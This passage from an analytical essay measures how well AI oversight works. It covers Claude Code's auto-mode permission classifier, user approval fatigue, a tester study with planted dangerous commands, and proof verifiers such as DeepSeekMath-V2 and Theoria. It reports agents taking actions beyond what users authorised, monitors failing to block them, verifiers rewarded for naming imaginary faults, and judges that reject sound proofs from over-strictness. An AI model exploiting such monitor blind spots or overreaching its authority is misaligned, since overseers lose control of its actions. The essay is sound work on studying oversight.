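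But frequent false rejections would also bring back the prompts auto mode is meant to avoid. Claude Code hands the decision back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The strict filter alone would reach twenty mistaken blocks after about 235 sound actions in a session, compared with 5,000 for both stages together. It would therefore send more decisions to users, which helps only if they read the prompts.

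Mistaken approvals are much harder to find than mistaken blocks. In the example, about one approval in 5,900 is dangerous, so a random check of a few hundred would almost certainly find none. Anthropic's configuration guide describes a list of recent denials, where a user can mark a blocked action for another try, but there is no matching list of approvals. After several blocks, Claude Code also offers to help the user describe which repositories and services to trust. Users can add stricter rules too, but the list shows them only blocked actions, so most of their corrections will probably make the classifier more lenient.

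### Outside tests

Two outside studies gave the classifier harder cases, and in both it had trouble telling dangerous actions from sound ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used requests that made the purpose clear but left the target or the level of risk open. Of 253 actions that changed something, 93 were edits inside the project, which never reached the classifier. Among the other 160, the classifier approved 70.3% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised and rejected 31.9% of those that didn't. Those rates give a c of 0.5 and a d' of about zero. With the edits included, the false-approval rate was 81.0%.

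Ji and colleagues stress that these requests differ from ordinary traffic, so their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. The results do suggest that a lower threshold wouldn't help with ambiguous requests, because a monitor with a d' of zero can only trade one kind of error for the other.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tasks with the same request and command, but the code behind the command was harmful in one and harmless in the other. They ran auto mode with a different company's model as the classifier, so their figures don't describe the deployed system. In their setup, auto mode blocked only 3.9% of the harmless tasks, but 62.7% of the dangerous ones ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when nothing checked the agent.

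Wu and colleagues' own monitor receives a report of what the command did when it ran in an isolated copy of the project. The monitor blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the harmless ones, for a d' of about 3.3. Without the report, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. Giving a monitor this report works much better than instructing it to be stricter.

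### What a permission prompt asks of the user

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with data on how users respond to Claude's requests. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which outline the work it intends to do.

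Anthropic's documentation only partly supports the idea that users approve so many prompts because refusing requires an explanation. According to Anthropic's guide to permissions, a user can attach a comment to either Yes or No on most prompts, but doesn't have to. Without a comment, a Yes lets the work continue, while a No normally stops it. If the user adds a comment to the No, Claude receives it as the reason for the refusal and carries on. So a user who wants the agent to continue in a different way has to write something. The prompt for a shell command can also offer three versions of Yes, one of which prevents similar prompts in future, but only one No.

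The interface for developers who build their own applications on Claude's agent software is more clearly one-sided. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* tells developers to include a message giving the reason when they deny an action, but describes no such message for approvals. A program can supply a stock phrase like "User denied this action", however, so the requirement needn't create any work for the user.

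The plan prompt is evidence that having to explain a rejection does not deter users much. Its only option for rejecting a plan, "No, keep planning", asks the user to tell Claude what to change. If the effort of explaining were the main deterrent, users would reject plans less often than commands, but they reject plans 13 times as often.

Plans and commands also differ in other ways. A plan comes before any of the work, so rejecting it interrupts little, and people ordinarily improve a plan by asking for changes. A plan is also easier to judge than a command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval prompts across several products and finds that plans and previews of file changes give the user the most information, while the common one-line command prompt gives the least.

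A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, either. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who cared only about danger would approve 99.9%. Users reject thirty times as many commands as that reviewer would, presumably because many of those commands were unhelpful rather than dangerous. The share of dangerous commands among those users are asked to approve may be higher than one in 1,000, since choosing "don't ask again" removes routine commands. Whatever the share is, the approval rate can't show whether users catch the dangerous ones.

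### The tester study

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
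| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. Blocking every command that either one flagged would have caught 89.6%, almost the same as using the classifier alone.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so nobody can calculate their d' or c. If they refused 3%, like users in general, their d' would be about 0.8 and their c about 1.5. That would make them much less sensitive and much more lenient than the classifier.

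Anthropic was testing its own product, and the study may exaggerate the gap. The testers worked in an environment made for the study, so a destructive command couldn't damage anything of theirs. Under the threshold formula, someone who loses nothing from a false approval has little reason to refuse. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it chose the planted commands, and commands that closely matched the classifier's block rules would favour the classifier. A developer working on a live system might well catch more than 13.6%, though reaching 89% would take a very large improvement.

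Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

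In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking people for approval. But he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim to have largely stopped attacks that hijack an agent through the content it reads. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, and in March it acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

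### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to prompts as they accumulate. Consistent with this, the testers refused about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat.

That decline is hard to interpret, partly because people who click quickly get through more prompts. Unless the study assigned the position of the planted command at random, the testers who saw it late may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic's figures also can't show whether the decline came from a change in sensitivity or in the criterion. If the testers refused 3% of harmless commands early on, a change in the criterion alone would cut that to about 0.5% later, while a steady 3% would mean that they had become worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones.

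Users' own accounts support the idea that approval becomes a habit. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people accept consent dialogs by rule of thumb when the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 user reports it examined. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, so even an attentive user couldn't have judged it.

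Some users who stop reading permission prompts still supervise the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a summary of Anthropic's usage research, reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong. Interrupting helps with a slow mistake but comes too late for a command that deletes something in a second.

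*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited, so a system that asks for approval three hundred times can be less safe than one that asks five times. A system can ask less often if it runs commands inside a sandbox, which limits what they can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%.

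People don't necessarily pay closer attention when they're asked less often, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved actions one at a time, one relied on an automated reviewer, and one set rules in advance to allow, refuse or ask about each type of action.

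Yan's reported differences imply that people who were asked to approve every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, compared with 54% for the automated reviewer and 40% for the group with rules. People with rules mostly chose "ask", so they still saw about 11 prompts each, down from 18. Even so, they approved more of the unrequested actions. In that group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, and a person had explicitly approved 133 of them.

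People therefore did at least as well as an automated reviewer in Yan's study and far worse in Anthropic's, but the tasks were very different. Yan's participants saw only 18 actions, two in five of them unrequested, and had just practised on examples of each type. Anthropic's testers faced a single dangerous command in a long series of ordinary ones. People probably review better when sessions are short and faults are common, but real permission prompts are more like what Anthropic's testers faced.

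A company that keeps human approval could copy the tester study by occasionally showing its developers a planted dangerous command that never runs. The company would learn how many dangerous commands they catch, and the developers would have more reason to read each prompt. It should also check how often they refuse harmless commands, because a developer who learned to refuse anything unfamiliar would also score well on the planted ones.

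## Proof verifiers that must support an objection or an approval

Two systems for checking mathematical reasoning require support for opposite verdicts. DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath-V2 treats a proof as correct when repeated checks find no fault that holds up. Theoria, built by two independent researchers, approves an answer only after accepting every step of a written argument for it. Neither team tested its system with the opposite requirement, so their results can't show how much of the difference in errors comes from this choice.

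### Rewarding a verifier for finding real faults

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to grade proofs. It lists any faults it finds and then gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal error or gap. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs on the same scale. In the first version, an answer in the required format earned

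reward = 1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|

The list of faults doesn't affect this reward. If the experts gave a proof 0, a verifier that also gave it 0 earned the full reward, even if the fault it described didn't exist.

DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to rate the verifier's critiques. A critique gets 0 if all the faults it lists are imaginary, 0.5 if some are, and normally 1 if they are all real. The verifier's new reward is the old one multiplied by this rating, so a critique that lists only imaginary faults earns nothing even when its score is right. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before.

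The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured the result. It also checks only objections, and is instructed to accept a critique that reports no faults even if the proof has obvious errors. A verifier that approved everything would therefore get nearly perfect ratings, and the average rating would rise if the verifier simply objected less often. The verifier's unchanged accuracy is evidence against a large drop in objections, but doesn't rule out a small one.

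### Whether checking objections causes leniency

Suppose the verifier gives a proof a probability p of being fatally flawed, and expects the fault it would name to earn an average rating of m if the proof is flawed. A score of 0 then earns p × m on average and a score of 1 earns 1 − p. Leaving out the middle score, rejecting pays only when

p > 1 / (1 + m)

If the verifier can always describe the flaw, m is 1 and the threshold is one half. If it expects a rating of only 0.5, the threshold rises to two thirds. The reward therefore encourages the verifier to drop rejections it can't explain, which is one of the four proposed mechanisms.

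But the same reward also encourages the verifier to get better at finding faults, and a similar experiment suggests that this effect can matter more. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained an open model to judge university-level proofs. One reward depended only on the verdict, and another also on how well the reasons matched an expert's analysis. The table converts the paper's results, with each row after the second adding to the one above it.

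| Training | Flawed proofs approved | Sound proofs rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 23.9% | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Reward for the verdict | 32.7% | 34.5% | 0.85 | −0.02 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 27.9% | 33.9% | 1.00 | −0.09 |
| More flawed and sound examples | 23.0% | 18.6% | 1.63 | 0.08 |
| Approval only if all eight passes approve | 15.0% | 20.6% | 1.86 | −0.11 |

Rewarding reasons seems to have made the verifier slightly more sensitive, and certainly no more lenient. The test had only 94 proofs, so the gain is a few proofs at most. Kong and colleagues checked the reasons for both approvals and objections against the experts' analyses, so the result supports checking reasons in general rather than checking only objections.

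Without such a check, verifiers often reject flawed proofs for bad reasons. Kong and colleagues tested 11 models and found that the share of flawed proofs caught fell by an average of 12 percentage points when a rejection counted only if its reasons agreed with the experts'.

### When no one confirms a fault

In its last two rounds of training, DeepSeek labelled new proofs without human graders. The verifier critiques each proof several times, and several runs of the meta-verifier check every critique that reports a fault. A critique counts as valid if most of those runs confirm it. The pipeline then looks at the critiques that gave the lowest score:

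- If enough of them are valid, the proof gets that score.
- If no attempt has produced a confirmed fault, the proof gets a 1.
- In any other case, the pipeline discards the proof or sends it to a human expert.

A proof can therefore count as correct without anyone having shown that it is. How safe this is depends on whether repeated attempts catch flaws that earlier ones missed. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of catching a flaw, 64 attempts will all miss it about once in 850 cases, but if the model can't recognise the flaw at all, more attempts won't help.

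In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), people checked work that a model had reviewed eight times. They found a substantive error in 7.5% of cases where all eight reviews had found none, and in 30.2% of cases where seven of the eight had found none. A single objection among eight therefore deserves attention, but it would be lost in a majority vote. The proof system in *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) rejects a proof if it has one concrete fatal defect, however many reviewers approve it in general terms.

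In DeepSeek's quality checks, the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment, but Shao and colleagues don't report separate rates for the two kinds of error, so d' and c are unknown. Encouragingly, experts judged that the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad when it searched for proofs that passed all 64 of its own checks.

### How Theoria certifies an answer

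Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe a procedure in which an answer has to earn approval:

1. One model solves the problem.
2. Another, the formalizer, rewrites the solution as a starting state and a series of small steps. Each step has one kind of justification: a cited result, a computation, or a fact given in the problem.
3. Separate judges check the starting state and each step. They ask whether the justification accounts for everything that changed, which is a stricter test than whether the new claim is true.
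4. A "pedantry filter" reviews each rejection. The judge has to number all its objections, and the filter can override the rejection only if every one is pedantic.
5. If a real objection remains, Theoria may add a standard convention of the field as an explicit assumption, with a published source.
6. If that doesn't resolve the objection, the formalizer can repair the argument or ask for a new answer. After a limited number of attempts, Theoria declines.

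Theoria places the burden of proof on approval, because an answer with no acceptable written argument fails. But a judge that rejects a step must still give reasons, which determine whether the rejection stands.

The filter addresses a common problem. Kong and colleagues analysed 95 sound proofs that GPT-5.5 had rejected and attributed 94 of the rejections to excessive strictness, often about conventional omissions or harmless notation. Other models are too lenient. Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished sound proofs from flawed ones about as well as GPT-5.5 did (d' of 1.5 and 1.4), but it was far more lenient (c of 1.1 and 0.1) and approved 62% of the flawed proofs.

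### One flawed proof and one sound proof

Here is a flawed proof that there are infinitely many primes. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add 1. No prime on the list divides the result, so the result is a new prime. The conclusion is true, but the last step is false because 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which equals 59 × 509. The correct last step is that the result has a prime factor missing from the list.

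In DeepSeek's pipeline, some critiques would probably identify the false step, and the meta-verifier could confirm the fault with one multiplication. If it confirmed enough of the lowest-scoring critiques, the proof would get a 0 or a 0.5. But an unsure verifier might write only that the ending needs more detail, and the meta-verifier might not confirm such a vague complaint. If no other attempt produced a complaint that the meta-verifier confirmed, the pipeline would label the proof correct.

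In Theoria, the formalizer would have to cite a result that leads from "no listed prime divides N" to "N is prime". No such theorem exists, so the judge should reject the step, and it can do so without finding a counterexample. The formalizer could then replace the claim with "N has a prime factor", and Theoria might certify the repaired argument. If the judges still rejected the argument when the attempts ran out, Theoria would decline to certify it.

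*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a record of Theoria checking a sound proof, Euclid's argument, in 16 steps. A judge rejected the second step because the formalizer had shortened the label "Assumption H (for contradiction)" to "Assumption H". The filter overrode the rejection as a change of notation, and Theoria certified the proof. DeepSeek's meta-verifier would presumably dismiss the same objection, leaving the proof with a score of 1.

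The systems differ more on a sound proof that is hard to write out in small steps. DeepSeek's pipeline approves it if no fault is confirmed, while Theoria declines it if the formalizer can't produce an acceptable version.

Some objections are hard to classify as either pedantic or correct. The step-by-step checker in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) approved only 8 of 11 valid proofs. It rejected one because it applied a definition literally where specialists assume a convention. Theoria's extra assumptions are meant for such cases. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) is stricter, letting an objection stand unless a second checker can quote the passage of the original proof that answers it. A doubtful objection would therefore survive in that system, but would fail in DeepSeek's unless most of the meta-verifier's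 runs confirmed it.

### Theoria's errors

Saldivar and Slivinski tested Theoria on 185 expert-level questions, mostly in mathematics. The solver got 155 right. For comparison, they used Claude Opus as a single judge on the same questions and told it to abstain unless it was highly confident. The table counts the solver's answers.

| | Wrong answers approved | Right answers declined | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
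| Theoria | 8 of 30 (27%) | 58 of 155 (37%) | 0.9 | −0.15 |
| Single judge | 14 of 30 (47%) | 21 of 155 (14%) | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Theoria was much stricter than the single judge, but apparently no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With only 30 wrong answers, the difference in d' could easily be due to chance. After any repairs, Theoria certified 96 right answers and 9 wrong ones, compared with 134 and 14 for the single judge. Theoria is therefore the better choice only if approving a wrong answer does more than about 7.6 times as much harm as withholding a right one. Some of the 9 wrong answers Theoria certified may not be wrong, since a panel of four models clearly agreed with the answer key on only one of them.

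Theoria did catch more planted errors. In 95 arguments with one error each, its judges caught 94.7% and a single judge caught 83.2%. Most of the gap came from hidden assumptions, of which Theoria caught 29 of 32 and the single judge caught 20. The two did equally well on arithmetic errors and misapplied theorems. If Theoria's judges were just stricter, one might expect them to catch more of those too, although both systems already caught over 90% of them. More likely, a hidden assumption is easier to spot when every change needs its own justification.

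Theoria and single judges tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than combining the judges of programming comments did. A majority vote of Theoria and two single judges approved 109 answers, and 102 of those were right.

The burden on approval is harder to meet when the models are weaker. Gupta and colleagues ran Theoria on open models, and in one diagnostic test of 100 problems, 88 runs finished. In 52 of those, the formalizer never produced a valid argument for the judges to read. Declining may still have been the safe choice, but the judges had not found those answers wrong, so counting these cases as detected faults would overrate the judges.

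On a set of science questions, the strongest setup certified 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of those answers were right, compared with 56.3% of the solver's first answers. Gupta and colleagues got a similar result by asking one model each question eight times and accepting only unanimous answers. This method also covered 35% of questions, with 82.9% right, and used about as much generated text. The difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

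Certifications that relied on an added convention were right less often (40 of 51) than those that didn't (52 of 54). The conventions may not have caused the extra mistakes, because problems that need one may be harder.

### Checking the stated reasons

Some reasons are easy to check. Anyone can confirm the objection to the flawed primes proof by multiplying 59 by 509, though finding those factors takes longer. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires an objection to come with evidence, such as a counterexample, that a verifier can check within a fixed budget. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), programs check the proposed counterexamples. An author reviewed 177 of the programs' decisions and found no mistakes caused by a faulty program.

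Reasons in ordinary prose are harder to check. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* illustrates this with refusals under written rules, which resemble a lender's refusal of credit. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets over the limit and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to bar them. A model's explanation mentioned only the assets, so it was true, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again. In six of the paper's seven rule systems, fixing just one of several independent reasons for a refusal almost never reversed it.

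The study's three LLM judges rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for correctness and for whether acting on it would work. The AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen explanation that would help than to one that wouldn't, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance.

| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for correctness | AUROC, correctness | AUROC, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
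| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The question about the outcome works better because it has a definite answer. A program can find that answer by changing the facts and reapplying the rules, much as running a proposed code fix tests a reviewer's objection. The program's answers also showed that Qwen judged outcomes poorly. Without cases with known answers, a developer couldn't have told which of the three judges to trust.

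A similar question for a proof verifier would be whether the proof would be complete if its author repaired exactly the faults listed. None of these studies asked this about proofs. Answering it would require a full list of faults, which Theoria's judges already have to give. With the refusals, asking for every reason raised the share of explanations that would help by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models with the most room to improve.

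An approval identifies no specific flaw, so checking it means checking the whole argument. Theoria's written steps should make that easier, but when outside models read condensed versions of its certified arguments on the science questions, they accepted only 61% to 68% of them. Two of the open models that audited these arguments agreed with each other barely more than expected by chance.

An approval is easy to check when the proof is in a formal language such as Lean, because a program accepts the proof only if every step follows. Gupta and colleagues point out that someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Most of the work that AI monitors review has no formal statement.
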